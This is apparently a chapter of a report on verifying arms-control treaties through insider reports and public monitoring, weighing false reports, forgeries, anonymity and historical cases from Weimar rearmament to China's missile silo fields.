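Janabi was safe abroad and able to speak freely, as Szilard wanted every informant to be. Protection makes it easier to tell the truth, but the prospect of asylum also gives people a reason to invent information. An inspectorate could weaken that incentive by basing asylum decisions on the danger a person faces, regardless of the value of their information. It would still have to deal with people like Janabi who have political reasons to lie.

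A story about trucks was also convenient to invent, because an empty building could not disprove it. In March 2003, Blix still hoped to develop random checks of road traffic. A report that no inspection could disprove deserves less weight than one that names a specific building and floor.

### Floods and forgeries

Most false reports will probably be honest mistakes. Others will come from people with a grudge or from foreign intelligence services, and some may come from the violator. Rotblat warned that a government planning to cheat, or a terrorist group, might flood the inspectorate with false alarms to discredit it. Portnoy worried that a flood would also make the inspectors slower and less alert.

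Suppose one true report arrives in a week with 1,999 false ones, and the inspectorate can investigate 20. If it chooses at random, the true report has a 1% chance of being investigated. A first screening that discards 95% of the false reports and wrongly discards 20% of the true ones raises that chance to about 16%, but the true report will still probably go uninvestigated.

Rotblat compared false reports to hoax bomb calls, which societies have learned to live with. But an airport can search a threatened aircraft in a few hours, while a vague report about a secret laboratory may take months to resolve. The inspectorate could decline to treat the number of reports as evidence and give priority to those that name a place and describe something inspectors could find there. If it were flooded with false reports, it could not safely blame the accused government, because a rival might have sent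 them.

Forged documents are a related danger. In early 2003 the IAEA received letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff soon found they were fakes, partly because the forgers had got officials' names and dates wrong. UNMOVIC also received forged and misleading papers, and concluded that inspectors must authenticate every document and check it against other evidence.

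Language models make this kind of checking harder. A forger can now ask a model to write a thousand letters that differ in style and detail, and to find mistakes in their names and dates. In Melman's day, producing that many convincing letters took a large staff, and an inspector might have noticed that several shared a typewriter or a turn of phrase. Different wording is no longer much evidence that two reports have different authors. Software can also generate convincing photographs, recordings and technical drawings.

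Some evidence is still hard to fake from a distance. An insider could send a machined part or a sample of material, or mention an unpublished detail that the inspectors already know from an earlier visit. A camera that digitally signs its pictures can help show that nobody has altered them, but the signature may also lead the police to the camera's owner. Inspectors can best check a document about a building by going inside.

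### Anonymous reports

Rotblat wanted the inspectorate to ignore anonymous reports and to investigate the sender's good faith before acting on any other. The European human rights convention also barred the Commission from considering anonymous petitions. A named sender can answer questions, and is less likely to lie if lying is punished. The rule would also make it harder to flood the inspectorate with false reports, since someone would have to put their name to each one.

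But Rotblat's rule would silence many of the people the inspectorate most needs to hear from. In a police state, an insider may dare to send only one letter. Even in democracies, most of the current AI employees who signed the 2024 open letter withheld their names. The rule would not have excluded Janabi, however, because he gave his name to the Germans.

The sender's name matters more for some reports than for others. If a letter describes a production line behind a false wall in a particular warehouse, inspectors can check the wall without knowing who wrote the letter. If it claims that a minister privately ordered a violation, its value depends almost entirely on who the writer is. A sensible inspectorate would use anonymous letters to decide what to investigate, but never as proof of a violation.

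An inspectorate can also question someone without learning their name. SecureDrop, which many newspapers use to receive documents, gives each source a code name for logging back in to read the journalists' questions. An inspectorate could use a similar system to ask what colour the doors were or which shift used a certain machine. Someone who had invented the factory would have to keep inventing consistent answers, though a language model could help with that too.

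As a middle course, the inspectorate can know the sender's name but keep it secret. That requires better security than the UN managed in Iraq. UNMOVIC admitted that it and its predecessor had lost some documents and had others stolen. It had chosen its encryption to keep out the Iraqis, and accepted that the most capable intelligence services might be able to break it. An inspectorate that received reports about the United States, Russia or China would have to protect its informants from those services. It would also need to control which of its staff could see the names, since some would be citizens of the accused country.

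Checking a report can reveal the informant. In Portnoy's second step, the accused government sees the report, and if only six people knew the fact in it, the police have six suspects. The inspectorate could instead visit the reported building as one of many apparently routine inspections, and confront the government only with what it found there. UNMOVIC showed that this is practical. According to UNMOVIC (2003), by the end of February 2003 it had made more than 550 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the inspectors were going.

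### The right to go and look

All of this depends on whether inspectors can get in. Melman wanted them to have unrestricted access to places and people. He described an illegal arms workshop hidden in a leather tannery that smelled so bad that the inspecting officers never thought of entering. A worker's letter could have told them about the workshop, but it would have been useless if they had no right to go inside.

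In the worked example, the chance of cheating after one credible report is 34%, which is too high to ignore but too low to act on without a visit. Suppose a visit would uncover a real violation 80% of the time. If inspectors find one, they have confirmed the violation. If they find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to about 10%, and the accused government has benefited from letting them in.

A government's refusal to admit inspectors is also informative if the treaty makes the right of access clear. Suppose cheating governments refuse 60% of the time, and innocent ones refuse 10% of the time to protect lawful secrets nearby. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating from 34% to 76%. If the treaty is vague and innocent governments refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises it only to 51%.

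The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the accused state cannot refuse it outright. No state has ever made such a demand. Governments have preferred to raise their suspicions privately, partly because a challenge that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The inspectorate cannot start a challenge inspection itself, so a chemist who reported a secret nerve gas plant to it would still need a foreign government to take up the case.

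## What past secret weapons programmes show

Melman believed that a single defector would be enough to reveal a secret weapons programme. Past programmes give some idea of whether he was right, and of whether a programme stopped after someone revealed it. Two of the best cases come from his own book.

### Weimar Germany

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned air forces and paramilitary organisations. In the 1920s the army evaded all three rules. It trained short-term volunteers, sent pilots to a secret school in the Soviet Union and hid weapons from the Allied inspectors. Melman describes weapons hidden inside hollow walls and others kept moving around the country as rail freight. Nobody has a reliable count of the people involved, but counting the volunteers, there were probably tens of thousands.

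The German public largely approved of the Weimar Republic's secret rearmament. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes this to resentment of the Versailles treaty's one-sided limits and to the poverty that followed the great inflation. According to Melman, people regarded any help to the inspectors as betrayal. Even the Social Democrats went along with it. One of them, the lawyer Paul Levi, told a court in 1928 that nobody in the party's parliamentary group seriously opposed the rearmament.

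Some journalists wrote about the violations anyway, and *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) examines four treason trials that followed. In 1922 a Bavarian court gave Felix Fechenbach five years in prison for passing information about paramilitary groups to the foreign press. A year later the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, gave Walter Oehme one year for reports of secret recruiting. In 1928 it sentenced Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob to nine months. Jacob had written that many of the 80 soldiers who drowned in a ferry accident were illegal volunteers, and Küster had published the story.

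The Allied governments learned little from these articles. By the mid-1920s they already knew of most of the violations and tolerated some of them, as Tscheu shows. The German Foreign Office worried more about newspaper readers in France and Britain, who might press their governments to be stricter. So public disclosure could still matter when governments already knew the facts and preferred not to act.

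The biggest disclosure came in December 1926. The *Manchester Guardian* reported the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, described them in parliament. The government fell the next day. But the Allied inspectors left Germany for good about six weeks after the speech, and the cooperation continued until 1933.

### The trial of Carl von Ossietzky

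In March 1929 the weekly magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser that accused the army of secretly building an air force. Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with treason. The Atavist Magazine's *The Good Traitor* claims that few people knew of the rearmament before the article, which is hard to reconcile with Scheidemann's speech more than two years earlier. The Foreign Office stalled the case as long as it could. In November 1931, after a closed trial, the Reichsgericht sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison.

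The *New York Evening Post* pointed out that the court had in effect confirmed the accusation by convicting them. Portnoy later predicted that governments that suppress reports would in effect confirm them. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor until 1926, had already argued in 1922 that revealing an illegal arms depot did little harm to Germany, but that prosecuting the person who revealed it would suggest that the government wanted to hide it.

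Kreiser fled to France and published more from there. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and came out in December under an amnesty. The Nazis arrested him again in February 1933, within hours of the Reichstag fire. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Carl von Ossietzky* says guards at the Sonnenburg concentration camp severely mistreated him. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, three years after Hitler began rearming openly.

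A legal duty to report violations would have to overcome reasoning like the court's. In Oehme's case, it held that the Treaty of Versailles bound the German state but not its citizens, and that a citizen's highest duty was to the good of that state. In 1928 it criticised Küster and Jacob for going to the public before the authorities. Their lawyers replied that the defence ministry never responded to such complaints, and the minister at the time acknowledged that this had been a problem under his predecessor.

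The penalties were lighter than Ossietzky's famous case suggests. The Reichsgericht convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases, most of them involving communists. The average sentence was eighteen months in a fortress, the mildest form of imprisonment, and parliament repeatedly passed amnesties. Küster and Jacob never served their nine-month sentences. Tscheu concludes that the trials had little lasting deterrent effect. But these journalists had a public following and many of their reports were inaccurate, whereas an engineer in a hidden factory would have known more and had fewer people to defend him.

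Germany's Federal Supreme Court reviewed Ossietzky's conviction between 1988 and 1992 and refused to overturn it, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2015). The West German parliament had reformed the law in 1968, and *Aus der Chronik des Nobelpreises für Carl von Ossietzky* (1969) cites a government bulletin's assurance that such a case could not happen again. Since that reform, German law has not treated a breach of an arms limit as a state secret if the government is hiding it from its treaty partners. Giving the information to a foreign power can still be treason if it endangers the country's security, and the law is unclear on whether an international inspectorate would count as a foreign power.

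### The Haganah

In Palestine, nobody seems to have talked. The Haganah made small arms, grenades and mortars for about twenty years under British rule, and smuggled in heavier weapons. It ran its headquarters from offices that looked like ordinary businesses and moved weapons by the truckload. The British suspected that weapons workshops existed, and they could search houses under curfew and inspect roads, ports and airports. Yet by Melman's account they missed at least 99 per cent of the arms.

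That figure may be biased, because Melman relied on people who had run the system and were proud of it. In June 1946 the British found more than 300 rifles and about 100 mortars at a single kibbutz, Yagur. But even if they found several times more than Melman thought, the workshops kept going.

This case is a problem for Melman's argument that the mix of trades in a weapons programme makes it hard to keep secret. The Haganah drew its workers from a community whose members trusted each other more than they trusted the British, so it did not matter how many trades they came from.

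Melman concluded that both programmes depended on three conditions. A core of committed people was prepared to take risks, much of the population and some kind of government shielded them, and the organisers learned to make their work look ordinary to the inspectors. He argued that a population as willing to report violations as the people in his 1958 poll could have thwarted both programmes. That may be true of Palestine, but in Germany the Allies already had plenty of information and chose not to use it.

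### The evasion teams

Melman asked three evasion teams to plan violations. The teams worked separately, had different mixes of occupations and included no soldiers or officials. Melman warned that their reports might dismay readers, and that full-time military professionals had probably thought of more ways to violate an agreement.

All three teams found that producing complicated weapons in secret would be extremely difficult, however ingenious the organisers were. One team judged, and Melman agreed, that a government would be most likely to succeed by hiding weapons while the disarmament agreement was coming into effect, before inspection was fully under way.

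Hiding finished weapons takes few people, so inspection by the people would be least useful against the method most likely to succeed. Melman suggested that early agreements might have to stop production but let governments keep their existing arms if they registered them, which would give governments less reason to hide them. He also wanted every government to give the inspectorate a list of every place where it did confidential work, so that a secret site missing from the list would be suspicious.

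### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a large secret that was kept. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and several times that number worked on it at some point during the war. Most of them did not know what they were making. The army had run it for about three years when President Truman announced its existence on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

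The Manhattan Project leaked a good deal, and Army security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of classified information being passed on. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a mysterious closed town in New Mexico, named Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and repeated rumours that he was working on weapons. The censors had already asked editors not to mention atomic research, and the story did not spread. Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have realised from the article that the United States was building an atomic bomb.

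The people who deliberately revealed the secret gave it to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, described the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before the first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist, volunteered information at nineteen because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. Neither man informed the public. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence. Hall was never charged, and the public did not learn about his spying until the 1990s.

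So one defector was enough to inform a foreign government but no one else. An inspectorate could not count on that government to share what it knew. Stalin had no interest in revealing that he had spies at Los Alamos, and was using their information to build his own bomb.

The project is only a rough guide to how people would behave under a treaty. The country was at war, no agreement banned the bomb, and many of the scientists feared that Germany would build one first.

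### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, The Irish Times' obituary of the programme's first major defector, puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians. Later estimates for the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, run to tens of thousands.

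Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The CIA blamed a weapons laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed infected meat. The stalemate lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England and questioned him at length.

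Pasechnik's account did not become public for some time. Britain quietly shared it with the United States, and the National Security Archive notes that President Bush did not raise the subject when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The two leaders had other urgent matters to discuss, including the future of Germany. The Spectator (1993) said it was the first publication in Britain to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected.

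When Britain and the United States protested in private, the Soviet leaders put them off. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents which show that the leaders were debating the cover-up among themselves. In January 1991 the Soviets allowed a British and American team to visit four sites. The visitors saw enough to support Pasechnik's account, but their hosts obstructed them and admitted nothing.

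In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, defected to the United States and changed his name to Ken Alibek. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that he confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Alibek's *Biohazard* describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. But because the work was divided up, even Biopreparat managers as senior as Alibek did not have the clearance to know how the political leaders and the army had made the main decisions.

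Alibek had thought the Soviet programme was defensive because he believed that the Americans had secret biological weapons too. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites, and came away convinced that the American programme had ended long before. This helped persuade him to resign soon afterwards. An inspectorate might therefore gain more informants by showing people that the rival is complying than by appealing to their loyalty to mankind.

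Moscow admitted to the programme only after the Soviet state had collapsed. According to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it as president of Russia and promised that it had ended. Russia then agreed to let the two Western governments visit its sites, but the talks stalled, and the visitors never got into the main military laboratories. Pasechnik lived quietly in Wiltshire until his death in 2001.

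### Two men who went to the press

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, the Israeli nuclear centre in the Negev desert. It employed about 2,700 people, of whom roughly 150 were allowed into the underground building where he worked. American scientists had toured Dimona almost every year during the 1960s without finding that building. Vanunu took about sixty photographs inside it, left his job in 1985 and went abroad. Nuclear scientists questioned him for the *Sunday Times* before it published his account in October 1986, and they concluded that Israel might have made material for as many as 200 bombs.

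By then he had disappeared. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. He served eighteen years in prison, about eleven of them in solitary confinement, and the government has kept him from leaving the country since his release in 2004.

Most experts believed him, but nothing happened to the programme. American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had nuclear weapons, so governments mainly learned the size of the arsenal. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not violated the treaty. No inspectorate had the right to follow up the photographs, and the Israeli government still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

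Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, where his job included checking that foreign spies could not detect the institute's work. In October 1991, two months after a failed coup had weakened the security services, he wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the institute was still developing new weapons while the government negotiated a ban. Few people noticed. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, repeated the charge in *Moscow News*, and the authorities arrested Mirzayanov the following month.

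Mirzayanov's case went better than Ossietzky's. Scientists and politicians abroad protested, and a colleague, Vladimir Uglev, threatened to publish the formulas of the new agents if the prosecution went ahead. The prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, after a closed trial had begun. Mirzayanov moved to the United States the next year.

The disclosure had much less effect on the weapons, which are now known as Novichok agents. Diplomats had just finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its lists of chemicals did not include them. The convention covered them anyway, because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but inspectors had no declared stocks to count. In September 2017 the convention's inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later somebody used a Novichok agent to poison a former Russian spy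 in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and said it had never had such a programme. The member states added the agents to the lists in 2019, 27 years after the article in *Moscow News*.

### Hussein Kamel

Only one of these insiders, Hussein Kamel, took his information to an international inspectorate. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the programme himself as head of Iraq's weapons industries. UN inspectors had been working in Iraq since the Gulf War ended in 1991, and for four years the government had denied having biological weapons. It had left weapons out of its first declaration, which is roughly what Melman's evasion team recommended.

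The inspectors were already close to the truth when Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. They had found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. Faced with this evidence, the government had admitted in July that it had produced biological agents, but not that it had put them into weapons.

After his escape, the government assumed he would tell the inspectors everything. Before they had even met him, it blamed him for the deception and led them to a farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. A government that expects exposure may confess first to get some credit, so one well-informed defector can be much more valuable than the facts he brings.

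Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. American and British leaders later cited his defection as proof that Iraq could deceive inspectors, but left out this claim, which turned out to be largely correct. The same governments accepted Curveball's invented story, and they tended to believe informants who confirmed what they already thought.

### Natanz

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, one of them near the town of Natanz. The group is the political wing of the People's Mujahedin, which the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. It wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. Independent analysts later identified it as a plant for enriching uranium, a process that can also produce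 material for bombs. When the IAEA's director visited in February 2003, he saw about 160 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, already in place.

People still disagree about who discovered the site. The exiles say they had sources inside Iran. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued in 2006 that American intelligence had been watching Natanz before the press conference and had already told the IAEA about the site. Several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave the exiles the information to make it public without revealing its source. These accounts could all be partly true, since more than one intelligence service may have been watching and the exiles may also have had their own sources.

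The exile group that reported Natanz may have relied on Iranian workers or on Israel, and nobody outside the group and the intelligence services can settle which. If the source was Iranian workers, Natanz is the best modern example of reporting by insiders, but if it was Israel, the group was the messenger for espionage. Natanz is therefore weak evidence for inspection by the people.

Whoever was behind it, the announcement led inspectors to find that Iran had been working on centrifuges for about eighteen years and had not declared some of its experiments. Building Natanz in secret was harder to call a violation, because Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran suspended enrichment for a while under European pressure, then began enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006.

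### How the secrets came out

| Programme | People involved | Time before disclosure | Who revealed it, and to whom | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Probably tens of thousands, with volunteers | A few years | Journalists and politicians, to the public | Continued, and became open in 1935 |
| Haganah workshops | Unknown; over 100 in some workshops | About 20 years without exposure | No known informer | Continued until independence |
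| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | Less than 3 years | Spies, to the Soviet Union | Continued; Truman announced it |
| Soviet biological weapons | Thousands in Biopreparat, more elsewhere | About 15 years | Pasechnik, to British intelligence | Russia admitted it in 1992; military sites stayed closed |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona | About 20 years | Vanunu, to a newspaper | Continued |
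| Novichok agents | Unknown | About 20 years | Mirzayanov, to newspapers | Russia denied it |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Unknown | About 10 years | Kamel, to UN inspectors | Iraq admitted it and handed over documents |
| Natanz | Unknown | About 2 years of construction | An exile group, to the press | Inspections followed; enrichment began in 2006 |

Apart from the atomic spies, the insiders in the table spoke ten years or more after their programmes had begun. With such a delay, reports would come far too late to stop the two-year missile programme that Melman had in mind. The German journalists were quicker, but they worked in a republic with a partly free press, and the Allies already knew much of what they revealed.

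Most of the insiders also had to leave their country before speaking out. Pasechnik, Alibek, Vanunu and Kamel all spoke abroad, and Mirzayanov waited until the Soviet Union was collapsing. These cases suggest that help with leaving, which Szilard offered, may matter more than a safe way to report from home.

The informants were rarely ordinary workers. Kamel ran Iraq's weapons industries, Alibek was second in command at Biopreparat and Pasechnik directed an institute. Senior people understand the whole programme, can travel and are easier to believe. Only Vanunu resembles the technician in Melman's argument, and he needed photographs to convince people. So the number of people in a programme may be a poor guide to its risk of exposure. A government could lower that risk considerably by watching a few dozen senior people and stopping them from travelling abroad.

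Foreign intelligence services received or checked much of this information and decided when to release it. Their involvement helped to establish whether Pasechnik was telling the truth, but it also kept his story from the public for three years.

One leak was usually enough to show that a programme existed. Stopping it depended on how much power other countries had over the government and whether they wanted to use it. Iraq gave way because it had lost a war and was under heavy sanctions. Israel had powerful supporters and had broken no treaty, so it could ignore Vanunu's disclosures. The Allies had the power to punish Germany in the 1920s but lost interest in doing so.

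### Programmes that nobody exposed

Like the scandals that Grimes studied, these cases exclude programmes that stayed secret. South Africa's nuclear programme might easily have been one of them. The country built six nuclear bombs with a workforce of a few hundred, then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Foreign governments had been suspicious since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site. But apparently no insider had publicly exposed the bombs before President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that they had existed. Without his announcement, historians might still disagree about whether South Africa had built them.

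The Haganah and the Manhattan Project are known in such detail because their organisers won and were happy to talk afterwards. Organisers who lost, or who still have something to hide, have no reason to talk. Insiders' true record as reporters is therefore probably worse than the table suggests.

Two other gaps in the record have the opposite effect and lead it to understate the role of informers. If a government dropped plans for a secret programme because it feared informers, the decision would leave little trace, so historians cannot count the violations that such fear prevented. Intelligence services also protect their sources. If a service had kept Pasechnik's name secret for fifty years instead of three, historians might credit satellites or intercepted messages with exposing Biopreparat. Nobody knows how large any of these gaps is, and eight cases are too few to support a percentage.

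No treaty required these people to report or protected them when they did. A duty to report alone would not have helped several of them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so Pasechnik would have had nowhere to send a report. Vanunu's country had not joined the relevant treaty, and Mirzayanov published his articles years before the chemical weapons ban took effect in 1997.

Such a duty might have made the most difference in Weimar Germany, which had a treaty in force, foreign inspectors in the country for much of the 1920s, and citizens willing to speak. Its supreme court convicted Oehme partly because the treaty placed no obligations on him. A clause like Rotblat's would have removed that argument, but the judges could still have appealed to the good of the state, and the Allies would still have had to want the information.

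## Watching from outside: satellite images, public records and volunteers

Insiders usually exposed secret weapons programmes years after the work had begun, and most had to leave the country first. Outside observers do not have to wait for an insider to speak. From 2011, American officials and researchers increasingly used the term "societal verification" for such monitoring by anyone with a phone, a sensor or a commercial satellite image.

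### Balloons, tablets and a competition

Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verifying arms treaties, made the case for involving the public in verification in *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud* (2011), a lecture at Stanford University. She used as her model a contest held in 2009 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams entered, and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in under nine hours.

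The MIT team won by paying recruiters as well as finders. It promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. The payments for one balloon could never add up to more than $4,000, so the prize would always cover them.

Gottemoeller imagined a government that wanted to prove it had no extra missiles in its forests. It could invite the public to look for them, in what she called a "public verification challenge". She recognized that the missiles might be underground and that the government might rig the search. False sightings are another problem. The MIT team received more than 200 reports of balloons, and only 30 to 40 were accurate. DARPA had also put its balloons where people could see them, which a government hiding missiles would not do.

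Gottemoeller's other main idea required less of volunteers. In *Mobilizing Ingenuity To Strengthen Global Security* (2013), she pointed out that tablets contain motion sensors that can detect small earth tremors. If many tablets shook at once, the cause would be either an earthquake or a nuclear test, and official instruments could determine which.

Seismologists at Berkeley later built something similar, a phone app called MyShake. Released in 2016, it can record a magnitude 5 earthquake from about ten kilometres away. But a small underground nuclear test produces a weaker tremor, usually in a remote place with few phones. Phones would therefore add little to the official network for the nuclear test ban, which detected North Korea's first test in 2006 from as far away as South America, even though the test was smaller than a kiloton.

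In a 2012 contest, the State Department asked the American public, "How Can the Crowd Support Arms Control Transparency Efforts?" More than 500 people expressed interest. Lovely Umayam, a graduate student, won with Bombshelltoe, an educational website about nuclear issues and culture. The runners-up proposed an online game about checking compliance and an app that rewarded users for sharing information about arms agreements. These projects might have taught people about treaties but were unlikely to detect violations by governments.

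### A definition without whistleblowers

Two years later, a working group that included American officials redefined the term in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) as a process by which states or international organisations use information from individuals or expert communities to verify a treaty. Governments could observe what people were already publishing or mobilise them to produce new data, but they would not ask citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". The group rejected the older name, inspection by the people, because that idea relied almost entirely on whistleblowing.

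The study begins with an imaginary case in which a blogger posts a satellite image of a new building, and specialists in several fields work out that the building looks suspicious. Meanwhile, officials compare the image with those from their own spy satellites and ask suppliers whether anyone has tried to buy sensitive materials. The group concluded that governments were not ready to respond if the outside experts disagreed with them. It recommended that each government decide which agency should lead, experiment with allies and begin writing rules on privacy.

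Under the new definition, volunteers avoid the conflict with secrecy laws, and many more people have become observers. But most of them, such as a person who photographs a factory from the road, know much less than the workers whose inside knowledge Melman wanted.

### Doubts in India, Egypt and Malaysia

Volunteers take risks even in this milder version. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim debated whether people in developing countries would take part. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, from India, thought it might be irresponsible to encourage them in some countries, because officials could punish volunteers who had broken no law. She also observed that many people in former colonies see arms control as a tool of Western domination.

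Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, from Egypt, was more hopeful. He said that when thieves took radioactive material from the site of a planned Egyptian nuclear plant in early 2012, Facebook users reported the theft hours before the state media did. But he acknowledged that many people in the Middle East resent Israel's nuclear monopoly, and he wondered whether a campaign for societal verification might lead some of them to conceal what they knew.

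Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, hoped that engineers and suppliers would watch for illegal exports to protect their own reputations. Rajagopalan, who had visited several of India's industrial clusters for a study of security, replied that large firms with international business generally followed the rules, but many small ones did not even obey existing law. This is a serious weakness because a government buying parts for a secret programme would look for careless suppliers.

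### The silo fields

Open-source monitoring had its clearest success in 2021. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis, was studying pictures from Planet, a company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. Near Yumen, in China's western desert, he found what looked like a field of silos for intercontinental missiles. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120 under construction.

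Less than a month later, Matt Korda found a second field near Hami, 380 kilometres to the northwest. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes domes over at least 14 silos and ground cleared for another 19, laid out in a grid that suggested there would be about 110 in total. In August a US Air Force research institute announced a third field, in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

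The domes hid the digging, but they also helped analysts recognise the sites, because China had put up similar ones at a missile training area. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* cautions that identical domes do not prove identical construction underneath. Satellite radar imaging through one dome showed activity in the middle, where the hole would be, but little else.

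The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reported that Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, encouraged the analysts to keep looking and joked, "I usually have to pay someone to do that." In 2023 the US Defense Department said China had finished at least 300 silos in the three fields and put missiles in some of them.

The original pictures could not show how many missiles China intended to put there, because empty silos look much the same from above as loaded ones. Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) noted that China had built decoy silos before, and that the United States had once planned to move its missiles around a large group of silos so that Soviet planners would not know which ones were full.

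China also seems to have made little effort to hide the fields. The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) judged that China was clearly building them to be discovered, and suggested that they might be a negotiating ploy. No treaty limited China's silos, so it had no inspectors to deceive. The discovery therefore shows that outsiders can find very large outdoor construction sites without government help, but it is little evidence of whether they could find a workshop that a government has disguised.

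### The Landmine Monitor

Unlike the silo hunters, who chose their own targets and could stop whenever they liked, the Landmine Monitor is a permanent organisation that checks compliance with one treaty, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines but has no inspectorate. Each government reports on itself once a year, and the other parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission, though they do not appear to have done so. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, set up the Monitor in 1998 to fill this gap. Its researchers compare governments' reports with news, interviews and the records of mine-clearance teams, and publish their findings every year.

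In 2011 troops of Yemen's Republican Guard laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital, and villagers began to step on them. Journalists and Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the Monitor, gathered testimony and photographs, and campaigners pressed Yemen for an explanation. In November 2013 the prime minister's office admitted that a violation had occurred. The president in power when the troops laid the mines had left office more than a year and a half earlier, which probably made the admission easier.

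The Monitor is much weaker on stockpiles. Mines in a field eventually injure people, who can be interviewed, but for mines in storage the Monitor depends mainly on governments to say how many they have. Its organisers do not present it as a formal inspection system, and they avoid sending researchers into active fighting. A covert AI training run would be more like a stockpile than a minefield, because it would leave no injured people to interview.

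### What can go wrong in public

Data from volunteers' sensors can also identify the volunteers. A network can use a phone's tremor reading only if it knows roughly where the phone was, and the police could use the same record to follow its owner. In Physics Today's *Key US official calls for new technologies to better verify nuclear pacts*, Gottemoeller warned that a network of tablets would have to protect their owners' identities. Removing names may not be enough to protect sensitive places. In 2018 people found the outlines of military bases on a map of exercise routes that the fitness company Strava had published without users' names.

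Public mistakes are also hard to take back. In 2011 a team of Georgetown University students, led by the former Pentagon official Phillip Karber, studied the tunnels where China keeps missiles. They suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most specialists thought it had a few hundred. Their work received wide press coverage and reached senior Pentagon officials. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists then traced the warhead figure to a single Chinese web post from 1995, which later posts had repeated, so that the figure seemed to have several sources. An inspectorate could have discarded the figure without making it public.

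Outsiders also watch some countries more closely than others. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* borrows the phrase "selective gaze" to describe how analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, tend to study countries their own governments already worry about. These analysts depend on satellite companies that vet their customers and often sell most of their images to governments. In 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the country. Parties to a treaty that relied on such monitoring could reasonably complain of unequal treatment.

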